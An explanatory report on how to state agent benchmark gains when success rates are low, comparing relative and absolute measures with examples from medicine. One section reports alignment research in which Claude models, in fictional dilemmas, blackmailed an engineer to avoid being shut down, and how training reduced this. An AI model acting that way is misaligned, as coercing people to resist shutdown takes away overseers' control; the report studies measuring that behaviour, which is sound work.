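# Reporting gains on agent benchmarks when success rates are low, seeds are few and several variants are compared

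## What is compared when variants of an agent are evaluated?

An AI agent is a language model that receives a goal, then repeatedly uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, reads the results and chooses its next step until it stops. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a similar definition. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent has completed each one. Researchers who train agents use benchmarks mainly to compare versions of an agent. They change something in the training or design, run the old and new agents on the same tasks, and report how much the success rate has risen.

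Researchers often report gains on agent benchmarks as relative percentages. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a 50% gain means 50 more successes if the agent already solved half the tasks, but only four more if it solved one in twenty-five. Training is also expensive, so researchers may repeat it only two or three times. They often try several changes in one study and then break the results down by type of task. These practices are sensible, but together they make it easy to get a striking percentage, which is hard to judge on its own.

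### How an agent passes or fails a task

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores the agent's performance. A good grader checks what the agent did, which may differ from what it reported. For example, if a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. On OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, scripts inspect the files, settings and databases the agent leaves behind.

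Other tasks need more judgement to score as a success or failure. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) tests agents on research questions with a definite answer, and a second language model judges whether the agent's final answer is correct. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents small machine-learning projects to improve. Each result is a number, and the agent succeeds if it beats the starting program's score by more than 10% of that score's absolute value and by more than 0.01. Any other outcome, whether a near miss or a crash, counts as a failure.

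However success is checked, the success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. It depends on both the model and the surrounding software, which supplies the tools and returns their results to the model. A researcher can therefore try to raise it by retraining the model or rebuilding the software.

Low success rates are often deliberate. Anthropic recommends that tests of new abilities start with tasks the agent struggles with, because a test that agents already pass leaves no room to measure improvement. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long and repetitive computer jobs, people completed 82.62% of the tasks. Of eight agents, five completed none, two completed less than 3%, and the best, which used GPT-5.4, completed 11.53%. Newer models may well do better on these jobs, but once most agents pass a benchmark, it stops being useful for comparing them and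 researchers have reason to look for a harder one.

### Variants, seeds, runs and domains

A study of this kind compares one or more variants with a baseline, the unmodified method. A variant is one version of a training method or agent design. Researchers usually have several, partly because they do not know beforehand which idea will work, and partly because when a method has two new components, they want to know which one helps.

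Chance can affect training through the order of the practice tasks, the starting values of the weights that training adjusts, and the actions that the model tries. A training seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and a checkpoint is the model that one training run produces. Each new seed gives a new checkpoint, so two checkpoints of one variant are trained the same way except for these random choices. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the seed set the order of the training data and the initial values of a small block of added weights, while every other setting stayed the same.

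There is more luck to come when the researchers test the checkpoint. An evaluation run is one pass of one checkpoint over the benchmark's tasks, and an agent that passes a task on one run may fail it on the next. *ComputerSD* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, averages its results over three evaluation runs for this reason. That is a different thing from training with three seeds. Repeated runs measure how steadily a given checkpoint performs; only new seeds can show whether the training method would produce a good checkpoint again. The phrase "averaged over three runs" fits both cases, so a reader has to find out which of them a paper means. (How far each kind of luck moves a score is a matter for measurement.)

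A domain is a group of similar tasks within a benchmark, such as spreadsheets or web forms. Researchers split results by domain to learn which kinds of task improved and whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar work. *ComputerSD*, for example, leaves all tasks that involve the Chrome browser or several applications at once out of training. It then reports results separately for 222 tasks from the domains kept in training and 139 from the two left out. Splitting leaves fewer tasks in each part and, on a hard benchmark, very few successes.

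Evaluating a few variants of an agent can involve many comparisons. In a paper from the autumn of 2026, Liu and colleagues took one model with 8 billion parameters and trained six variants of a research agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Four variants follow older agent designs. The other two use the team's own design, one with an ordinary reward for correct answers and the other with additional reward signals, and the first is the direct baseline for the second. The team trained each variant with three seeds, which produced eighteen checkpoints. They tested on three benchmarks, of 150, 103 and 100 tasks, and split two of them into three levels of difficulty. Counting averages and splits, the main table has nine success rates for each trained variant, 54 in all. Another table covers five more versions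 of the reward, each trained with a single seed.

Yu and colleagues trained two base models by several methods and tested them on 35 tasks from five areas of machine learning. Of these tasks, 25 resemble the training tasks and 10 draw on new data sources or prediction targets. Each checkpoint attempted every task ten times, giving 250 attempts on the first group and 100 on the second. Yu and colleagues describe these as "repeated task executions, not independent RL [reinforcement learning] training runs". For two of the methods, they also trained the larger model with three seeds. All three started from the same partly trained checkpoint, so the differences between them reflect only chance in the last stage of training.

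This is largely because a new evaluation run needs only the finished model, whereas a new seed requires repeating the whole training run. In work like that of Yu and colleagues, a single practice attempt may itself involve preparing data, training a small model and testing it.

### An invented example

This report uses an invented study as its running example. A research group has a benchmark of 200 tasks, with 40 in each of five domains. It trains a baseline and four variants, A to D, with three seeds each, and evaluates each of the fifteen checkpoints once. The best checkpoint solves only 17 tasks.

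Tasks solved by each checkpoint, out of 200:

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Total, out of 600 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 | 4.0% |
| Variant A | 8 | 9 | 7 | 24 | 4.0% |
| Variant B | 10 | 6 | 11 | 27 | 4.5% |
| Variant C | 17 | 9 | 10 | 36 | 6.0% |
| Variant D | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 3.5% |

The baseline's 4% is the base rate, the share of tasks on which the baseline shows the outcome researchers are counting. Here the outcome is success, but it could also be misbehaviour. Variant C's rate is 6%. Its absolute gain is that rate minus the baseline's, or 2 percentage points. Its relative gain is the absolute gain divided by the baseline's rate, or 50%. Medical researchers, who often study rare outcomes, call the absolute gain a risk difference. They also use the risk ratio, the variant's rate divided by the baseline's, which is 1.5 here.

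C has the highest total, and the group breaks its successes down by domain.

Tasks solved in each domain, all three seeds together, out of 120:

| Domain | Baseline | Variant C |
|---|---|---|
| Web forms | 2 (1.7%) | 12 (10.0%) |
| Spreadsheets | 5 (4.2%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| E-mail | 6 (5.0%) | 7 (5.8%) |
| File management | 4 (3.3%) | 4 (3.3%) |
| Calendars | 7 (5.8%) | 8 (6.7%) |
| All domains, out of 600 | 24 (4.0%) | 36 (6.0%) |

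Ten of C's twelve additional successes are in web forms. Nine of its twelve web-form successes come from the first of the three seeds. Each task was attempted once per seed, so the 600 attempts cover only 200 different tasks.

### P-value, confidence interval and power

Researchers usually use p-values to judge whether a lead like C's over the baseline could be luck, but p-values are easy to misread. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. For C, the main assumption would be that its training makes no difference to the success rate. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions were correct, and by convention a result is called statistically significant when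 the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that C is useless. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose to present this comparison because it looked impressive, which matters when several variants are compared.

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies, provided that the assumptions hold. The 95% applies to the method over many studies, not to any single interval, which either contains the true gain or does not.

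Statistical power is the probability, judged before the study, that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends partly on the number of tasks, as NAAIMES notes in its advice on choosing a benchmark. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is about a one in three chance that one result will be significant and the other will not, which a reader might well mistake for a contradiction.

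Training in statistics does not reliably prevent such misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including students, physicians, researchers and statisticians, and found that misunderstandings were common in every group. Presenting an estimate with a confidence interval instead of a p-value prevented some errors, but many remained.

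### Three headlines from the same counts

The group with variant C must now describe its result, and it could use any of three headlines that are arithmetically correct given the two tables.

"Variant C is 50% better" compares 6% with 4%, over all seeds and all domains. This is the most careful of the headlines, but it omits the two rates, which readers need to tell whether the agent has become useful or only fails a little less often. Readers also need to know whether twelve additional successes in 600 attempts are more than luck in training and testing would produce. It also matters that the group tried four variants and is reporting the best, because it might have made the same claim about B if B had come out ahead.

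The claim "Variant C more than doubles the success rate" compares C's best seed, which solved 17 tasks (8.5%), with the baseline's average of 8 tasks (4%). C's other two checkpoints solved 9 and 10. Anyone who adopts the method will train a new checkpoint with a new seed, and needs to know whether it will perform like the one that solved 17 or like the other two. The group would also have to explain why it compared C's best checkpoint with the baseline's average instead of the baseline's best checkpoint, which solved 9.

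"Six times better on web forms" compares 12 successes with 2. One more success for the baseline would have reduced the ratio to four. A reader would need to know whether the group had singled out web forms before it saw the results, since four variants and five domains give twenty places where a large ratio could appear. Nine of the 12 successes also came from the first seed, so the advantage might not appear again if the group trained C three more times.

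## What does a relative gain say when the success rate is low?

The claim that variant C is 50% better than the baseline comes from success rates of 6% for the variant and 4% for the baseline. Statisticians compare two rates in several standard ways, and the choice can make the same result look large or small. In the formulas below, b is the baseline's success rate and v is the variant's.

| Measure | Formula | Variant C |
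|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain (risk difference) | v − b | 2 percentage points |
| Relative gain | (v − b) / b | 50% |
| Risk ratio | v / b | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | [v / (1 − v)] / [b / (1 − b)] | 1.53 |
| Attempts per extra success | 1 / (v − b) | 50 |

The relative gain is the risk ratio minus one. The odds ratio compares the odds of success, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds are 24 to 576 for the baseline and 36 to 564 for C, so the odds ratio is about 1.53. On a hard benchmark almost every attempt fails, so dividing by failures gives nearly the same result as dividing by attempts, and the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. The two ratios differ more when success is common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a trial in which 73.8% of people with a fever took a malaria test when a subsidy was available, compared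 with 51% when it was not. The risk ratio is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7, so reading the odds ratio as "2.7 times as many people" greatly overestimates the effect.

Attempts per extra success corresponds to the number needed to treat in medicine, which is how many patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, point out that this measure makes costs easy to work out. Variant C gives a user one more success than the baseline in every 50 attempts on average. If each attempt with C costs ten cents more, each extra success costs five dollars. The measure becomes awkward when there is little or no effect. Variant B, half a point ahead of the baseline, needs 200 attempts for one extra success, and variant A, which ties with the baseline, would need infinitely many.

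A relative gain on its own leaves out the base rate. Colnet and colleagues give the example of a treatment for high blood pressure that reduces the risk of a stroke within five years by 40%, both for patients at moderate risk and for those at mild risk. In the moderate-risk group, 20% would have a stroke without treatment, so doctors must treat 13 patients to prevent one stroke. In the mild-risk group, 1.5% would, so doctors must treat 167. Reporting guidelines for trials, such as *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025), recommend giving both absolute and relative effects. However, *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (Hall, Watson and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so.

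### Counting failures instead of successes

The baseline fails 96% of the time and C fails 94% of the time, so C has 50% more successes than the baseline and about 2% fewer failures. The relative change therefore depends on which outcome is counted. Colnet and colleagues quote a 1958 article in which Sheps described having to decide "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". The absolute gain avoids this problem because a two-point rise in the success rate is also a two-point fall in the failure rate. The odds ratio avoids it too, because switching from successes to failures only inverts the ratio. C's odds of success are 1.53 times the baseline's, and its odds of failure are 1/1.53, or 0.65, times the baseline's.

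*Rethinking evaluation and relative performance*, a blog post about classifiers, recommends reporting relative changes in the error rate, because a fall in errors from 4% to 2% halves the mistakes users see, while a fall from 80% to 78% makes hardly any difference to them. This is good advice for a system that usually works, but for an agent that usually fails, it would reduce C's result to a 2% improvement, which seems too harsh if each completed task is worth something. Readers also still need the actual scores, because a fall from 2% to 1% has the same relative size as one from 40% to 20%, a limitation noted in the post.

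A change in success rate looks larger when it is reported relative to the rarer outcome, success or failure. Researchers tend to count successes on hard benchmarks and errors on nearly solved ones, which, intentionally or not, gives the more impressive percentage in both cases.

### When the baseline solves almost nothing

Suppose a variant solves four more tasks than the baseline on a 200-task benchmark, an absolute gain of two percentage points. Its relative gain then depends only on the baseline's success rate.

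| Baseline | Variant | Relative gain | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 22% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 4% | 6% | 50% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3% | 200% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 400% | 2.0% |
| 0% | 2% | undefined | 2.0% |

For a fixed absolute gain, halving the baseline's success rate doubles the relative gain, which grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. At zero, the relative gain is undefined because the formula divides by zero. In *OS-Marathon*, five of the eight agents completed none of the jobs, so an improvement on any of those five could be reported as an absolute gain but not as a percentage of the agent's score.

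Relative gains have a ceiling, which is lower when the baseline is higher. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* explains that the risk ratio in a study cannot exceed one divided by the baseline rate. If the baseline solves half the tasks, a perfect agent can only double the baseline's score. If it solves 80%, the largest possible relative gain is 25%, so no method could match C's 50%. If it solves 4%, as in the invented example, a perfect agent's score would be 25 times the baseline's. Comparing a 50% gain on a hard benchmark with a 10% gain on an easier one therefore partly compares the benchmarks themselves.

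### Averaging relative gains

Averaging relative gains across domains or models can give a misleading overall figure. In the invented example, C's relative gain is 500% in web forms, 17% in e-mail, 14% in calendars and zero in the other two domains. These average 106%, although C solved only 50% more tasks than the baseline. The absolute gains average two percentage points, which is also the overall absolute gain.

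The discrepancy arises because the plain average and the overall gain weight the domains differently. The overall gain of 50% is the average of the domains' relative gains weighted by each domain's share of the baseline's successes. Web forms had only two of the baseline's 24 successes, so their weight is one twelfth, whereas a plain average gives them one fifth. In a plain average, a one-point gain counts ten times as much where the baseline scores 2% as where it scores 20%, because each domain's gain is divided by that domain's own baseline.

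Colnet and colleagues call a measure collapsible if the overall effect is a weighted average of the effects in the subgroups. The absolute gain is collapsible, with the group sizes as weights. The odds ratio is not, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) identifies as a source of bias when researchers combine medical studies. If a variant raises success from 20% to 50% on the harder half of a benchmark and from 50% to 80% on the easier half, the odds ratio is 4 in each half. Overall success rises from 35% to 65%, an odds ratio of about 3.4.

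*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of average can matter. In this study, agents chose training data to improve small language models in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance. Three agent systems each worked on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, over five rounds of choosing data, training and testing. The team then scored the models on questions the agents had never seen, which gave each agent system fifteen results to average, one for each model in each domain. The figures below are for the checkpoint with the best average score on the practice tests.

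| Agent system | Average relative gain | Average absolute gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | +9.2% | +2.3 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.1% | +0.6 points |
| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash | +2.9% | −0.3 points |

CheetahClaw is almost level with Codex by relative gain, even though it made the models slightly worse in absolute terms. Its results on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, show how this can happen. The mathematics score fell from 65.33% to 56.67%, a loss of 8.7 points or 13%. The finance score rose from 24.50% to 28.63%, a gain of only 4.1 points but 17%. The relative gain in finance is therefore larger than the relative loss in mathematics, although the loss is twice as large in points. Over all five domains, the average change for this model is almost exactly zero in points but +2.6% in relative terms.

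Wang and colleagues warn that the relative figure "weights low-baseline cells heavily" and give both averages. The starting scores in their study ranged from about 18% to 71%. On a benchmark where some domains start at 2%, as web forms do in the invented example, a single domain can dominate the average relative gain.

The largest relative gain in the study was 63%, in medicine, where Claude Code raised Ministral-3-3B's score from 23.65% to 38.46%, a gain of 14.8 points. Wang and colleagues explain that the original model often failed to end its answer with the letter of one of the options, so part of the gain came from learning the answer format. They had told the agents that teaching a format would "buy nothing" in the final test. But the final medical questions came from the same collection as the practice questions, and the format evidently helped there too.

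This is a particular risk at low success rates. A model may score badly because it lacks the ability being tested, or because it has the ability but keeps making a trivial mistake, such as giving its answer in the wrong format. Fixing a trivial mistake can multiply a low score. The absolute gain has the same problem, since the 14.8 points also include the effect of better formatting. To find out what improved, researchers have to read the answers that failed before the training and succeeded after it.

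### Carrying a gain to another benchmark

A serious argument for relative measures is that they may hold steady where absolute ones do not. A doctor who reads about a trial wants to know what the treatment will do for a patient whose risk differs from the trial average. In the stroke example of Colnet and colleagues, the treatment reduced risk by 40% at both levels of risk, so the doctor could multiply the patient's own risk by 0.6. The average absolute reduction was 4.5 points, but a patient whose risk is only 1.5% cannot have a reduction that large. If relative gains were equally steady across agent benchmarks, C's 50% relative gain would be the most useful figure for anyone who wanted to try the method on other tasks.

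Medical statisticians disagree about whether ratios are steady in general, and if so, which ones. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argued that medicine should abandon the risk ratio in favour of the odds ratio. Their main argument is mathematical. If the odds ratio stays fixed while the outcome becomes more common, the risk ratio must shrink towards 1. With an odds ratio of 4, for example, a baseline of 1% rises to 3.9%, nearly a fourfold increase, while a baseline of 50% rises to 80%, an increase of only 1.6 times. Doi and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 140,620 trials. They recommend carrying the odds ratio to the new setting and converting it back into a rate with the formula

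new rate = (b × odds ratio) / (1 + b × (odds ratio − 1)),

where b is now the baseline rate in the new setting. *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk but not the Relative*, a later defence of this position, also recommends converting the final result into ratios or differences of risk so that people can interpret it.

Xiao and six co-authors (2021) replied that this reasoning is circular, because Doi and colleagues assume a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then show that it is constant under that model. Xiao and the co-authors had already documented cases where odds ratios failed to carry over, and they now examined how both ratios varied with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier trials). The charge of circularity seems right. Because the risk ratio has a ceiling, no risk ratio above 1 can hold at every possible baseline.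 But this doesn't prove that the odds ratio stays constant, or show which of the two varies less over the baselines that researchers meet in practice.

It is more helpful to ask, as Colnet and colleagues do, how the treatment works. One of their models is inspired by Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the game kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived. The survival rate therefore falls by a sixth in any group, healthy or sick, while the fall in percentage points depends on how many would have survived without the game. If a treatment instead prevents a fixed share of bad outcomes, the ratio of bad outcomes with treatment to those without it stays the same across groups. For an agent, the bad outcome is failure, so if C's training rescues a fixed share of the tasks that the baseline fails, the 2% fall in failures is the figure to carry over, and the 50%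 rise in successes will mislead.

The four candidates give very different forecasts for C on a harder benchmark and on two easier ones.

| What stays the same | Baseline scores 0.5% | Baseline scores 40% | Baseline scores 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain (2 points) | 2.5% | 42% | 82% |
| Ratio of successes (1.5) | 0.75% | 60% | 120%, impossible |
| Odds ratio (1.53) | 0.76% | 50.5% | 86% |
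| Ratio of failures (0.979) | 2.6% | 41.3% | 80.4% |

On the harder benchmark, the odds ratio and the risk ratio give almost the same forecast, so it hardly matters whether Doi and colleagues or their critics are right. On the benchmark where the baseline scores 40%, the two forecasts are nearly ten points apart. A result at 4% is not enough to tell which row is right, because all four agree there.

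The medical scores in the study by Wang and colleagues suggest that none of these quantities is reliable. Claude Code raised the score by 4.3 points for the model that started at 39.36%, 0.4 points for the one that started at 32.43% and 14.8 points for the one that started at 23.65%. These are relative gains of 11%, 1% and 63%, and the odds ratios also vary widely. The comparison is imperfect because the agent chose the training data separately for each model. Still, on any of these measures, the result for one model would have been a poor predictor of the results for the other two. Researchers who want to know how a method performs on a second benchmark should run it there.

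A more basic objection is that benchmark scores have no natural unit, because what a point is worth depends on which tasks the designers happened to include. If many tasks need the same skill, an agent that acquires it will gain many points at once. Ten of C's twelve extra successes, for example, were in web forms. If the designers had included 80 web-form tasks and 30 from each of the other domains, and success rates within each domain had stayed the same, C would have scored 7.0% against the baseline's 3.4%, a relative gain of 105%. With no web forms, it would have scored 5.0% against 4.6%, a relative gain of 9%. The absolute gain would also have fallen, from 3.6 points to 0.4.

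This is a good reason not to treat a 50% gain as 50% more ability, or two points on one benchmark as equal to two points on another. It matters less for the plain counts. C succeeded in 36 of 600 attempts and the baseline in 24. If the tasks resemble work that somebody wants done, each extra success has a value that does not depend on the scale.

### Falling rates of misbehaviour

Safety researchers often count an outcome they want to make rare, such as misbehaviour, and commonly report that a method cut it by a factor of N, where N is the old rate divided by the new one. Because the new rate is the denominator, N grows without limit as the new rate approaches zero.

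*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. It studies how Anthropic's models behave in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests. The researchers then trained it on transcripts in which the assistant resists similar temptations. The training worked much better when they had also prompted the assistant in the transcripts to reason about its values, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced the misbehavior rate further.

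| Training data | Misbehaviour | Fall from 22% | Cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists temptation | 15% | 7 points | 1.5 |
| Resists and reasons about values | 3% | 19 points | 7 |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% | 21 points | 22 |

The additional data removed two points of misbehaviour and tripled the factor.

Factors this large are also fragile. Kutasov and colleagues built another dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote the assistant's responses to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%, and the researchers credit the step with "a 19x reduction", which implies a rate of about 1% with it. When they left out a different step, in which Claude improved the prompts, the rate was 2%,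 a difference that they describe as within error bars. But if the rate for the full method were 2% instead of 1%, the 19-fold reduction would become 9.5-fold. The absolute reduction would hardly change, from 18 points to 17. The evidence that the rewriting step helped a great deal is therefore much firmer than the number 19. (How precisely a few hundred attempts can measure a rate near 1% is a separate question.)

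A larger factor can also go with a smaller absolute change. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They describe the effect of such training as a reduction by "more than a factor of 3". That is a much smaller factor than the rewriting step's 19-fold reduction, but the training prevented 46 cases of misbehaviour in every 100 attempts, while the rewriting step prevented 18. The two experiments used different tests, so these figures don't show which method is better, but a reader who saw only the factors would misjudge how much behaviour had changed in each.

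When the new rate is zero, the reduction can't be expressed as a factor. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, instead gives the rates, which are enough to show a large change. Earlier models blackmailed in up to 96% of cases (the rate for Claude Opus 4), while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on this test.

Expressing a change as a factor is more useful when the harm is serious and the system runs very often. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files once in 1,000 runs, and new training reduces this to once in 10,000. The absolute reduction of 0.09 percentage points looks negligible, but over a million runs it means 100 incidents instead of 1,000. "A tenfold reduction" conveys this better than the difference in points, and the expected number of incidents conveys it best.

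That calculation assumes that the reduction measured in a test will also hold in ordinary use, which it may not. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test greatly reduced misbehaviour on the test, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations.

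## How do relative figures change the judgement of doctors and patients?

Medical researchers have tested the effect of relative figures by describing the same treatment result to different people in different formats, usually assigned at random. They then ask how large the benefit seems and whether people would use the treatment. Everyone gets the same facts, so any difference between the groups' answers beyond what chance would explain comes from the format.

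*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl and colleagues, 2011) combined 83 such comparisons from 35 studies. It is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, and its search for studies ended in October 2007. For the benefits of treatments, it compared three formats: the relative reduction in risk, the absolute reduction and the number needed to treat.

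The studies used different questions and rating scales, so Akl and co-authors converted the results into standardised mean differences. Each is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. In the table below, a positive number favours the first format, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | More persuasive | Benefit seems larger | Better understood |
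|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute reduction | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about 75% of those who saw the absolute one. The effect is substantial, though the two groups overlap a great deal. It is the most certain result in the first row, and it held when the reviewers used only high-quality comparisons. The effect on perceived size is much less certain, since its interval runs from almost zero to 0.79.

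The estimated difference in understanding was 0.02, which suggests that people understand both formats equally well, but the interval is also consistent with a moderate advantage for either. *Evidence based risk communication*, a later review, concluded that absolute reductions were better for accuracy, although most of its studies were small and they varied widely.

Both reviews found that people had trouble with the number needed to treat. This suggests that the equivalent measure for agents, the number of attempts per extra success, would be a poor headline figure.

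Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because every comparison measured ratings or intentions instead of what people went on to do.

### Doctors reading about the same trial

Cochrane found no overall difference between health professionals and the public in how relative figures affected them, even though reading trial results is part of a doctor's work. Two experiments show the effect in doctors. Both used results from the Helsinki Heart Study, a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in about 4,000 middle-aged men, and presented each outcome as if it came from a separate trial.

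Bucher, Weinbacher and Gyr (1994), in *Influence of method of reporting study results on decision of physicians*, sent questionnaires to a random sample of 802 Swiss general practitioners and internists, and 499 completed them. Half of the questionnaires gave relative changes and half gave absolute changes over five years of treatment. The doctors rated the drug from −5 (harmful) to 5 (beneficial).

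| Outcome | Relative wording | Absolute wording | Average rating, relative minus absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any heart attack | 34% reduction | 14 fewer per 1,000 patients | 0.45 |
| Fatal heart attack | 26% reduction | 1 fewer per 1,000 patients | 1.15 |
| Death from any cause | 5.7% increase | 1.2 more per 1,000 patients | −0.19 |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are clear. The doctors who saw relative figures were also more inclined to prescribe the drug to a 55-year-old man with high cholesterol, by 0.54 and 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The two groups were almost equally inclined to prescribe when they read an identical item, which stated that 71 patients needed five years of treatment to prevent one heart attack. This suggests that the wording caused the earlier gaps, rather than a difference between the groups.

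The format made the most difference for the rarest outcome. The figures imply that about 4% of untreated men had a heart attack and about 0.4% had a fatal one. The 26% reduction in fatal heart attacks sounds nearly as good as the 34% reduction in all heart attacks, but preventing one case per 1,000 sounds far less impressive than preventing 14. Two outcomes are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result because a given relative reduction prevents fewer cases when the outcome is rarer.

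In *Measured enthusiasm*, Naylor, Chen and Strauss ran a similar experiment with 100 doctors at teaching hospitals in Toronto. Relative figures again led to higher ratings, but the gap was never more than 0.6 points on an 11-point scale. The number needed to treat made more difference. Doctors who read that 77 people had to take the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack rated it 1.8 points lower than doctors who saw the same result as an absolute reduction, and 2.3 points lower than those who saw a relative one. The format changed opinions but did not reverse them, and Bucher and colleagues caution that the ratings in their study do not show whether doctors would prescribe differently.

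### Whether more persuasion means worse decisions

A figure can be persuasive without misleading anyone. If people underestimate a useful treatment, a format that makes it more attractive might improve their choices. To tell whether it does, researchers need to know what people value as well as what they choose.

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, tried to measure both. They asked 2,978 people to imagine that they had high cholesterol and a doctor had offered them statins, which meant taking a pill every day and paying $50 a month. Participants first rated how much they would mind heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. They then saw the benefit in one of six formats, chosen at random, and decided whether to take the drug. In every format, statins lowered the ten-year risk of heart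 disease by 30%, from 6% to 4.2%. These rates are close to the 6% and 4% in the invented example, though here the lower rate is better.

Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose statins, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats. The researchers also estimated the share for people with different values, using a score for how much heart disease mattered to them compared with the cost and taking a daily pill.

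| Concern about heart disease, compared with cost and pills | Chose statins, relative format | Chose statins, absolute formats |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 66.3% | 46.4% |
| Median | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| Upper quartile | 83.5% | 62.7% |

People's values affected their choices in every format, as they should. But at each level of concern, the relative figure made people about 20 percentage points more likely to choose statins, slightly more than the difference between people at the lower and upper quartiles of concern. Less concerned people who saw the relative figure were therefore about as likely to choose statins as highly concerned people who saw an absolute one.

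The trial does not show which group chose better. But random assignment gave the groups similar values, so roughly one person in five would have decided differently after seeing the same benefit in another format, and the two decisions cannot both be right for that person. Participants did not seem to notice a problem, since their confidence in the decision was about the same in all six groups. Self-reported understanding was highest with plain counts, where 86% said they understood the information well, compared with 78% for the relative reduction and 73% for the absolute reduction.

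The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were volunteers who found the study mainly through links and e-mails. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 experiments, found a similar preference for treatments described with relative figures, but the effect was less convincing in good-quality studies and studies of actual decisions. A relative figure will therefore not necessarily produce a 20-point shift.

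The direction of the effect is better established. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments on people without medical training. Relative reductions had a stronger effect on people's intentions or behaviour than absolute formats in fourteen of seventeen comparisons, and the other three showed no significant difference. Most of these experiments measured intentions.

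A relative figure may still sway people who also see the absolute ones. In one experiment covered by Benda and colleagues, people who saw the two rates thought a treatment more effective when they also saw the relative reduction. The wording of absolute figures matters too. People worried less about a side effect when told that it would affect three more people in 100, on top of a baseline of ten, than when told that the risk was 13 in 100 instead of ten. There may be no neutral way to present a result, but a reader who has both rates can at least work out the other figures.

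People may also respond to a relative figure without paying much attention to its size. *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* reports that respondents were generally insensitive to how large the reduction was, even when they also saw the baseline risk. If so, much of the persuasion may come from the words "reduces the risk" and little from the percentage.

### Benefits in relative terms, harms in absolute ones

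Mismatched framing means giving a treatment's benefits in relative terms and its harms in absolute terms. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1% and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. An advertiser could say that the drug halves the risk of a stroke and causes serious bleeding in one more patient per hundred. Both statements are correct, but together they hide the fact that the two changes are equal in size. If the advertiser instead said that the drug doubles the risk of serious bleeding and prevents one stroke per hundred patients, the drug would sound like a bad choice.

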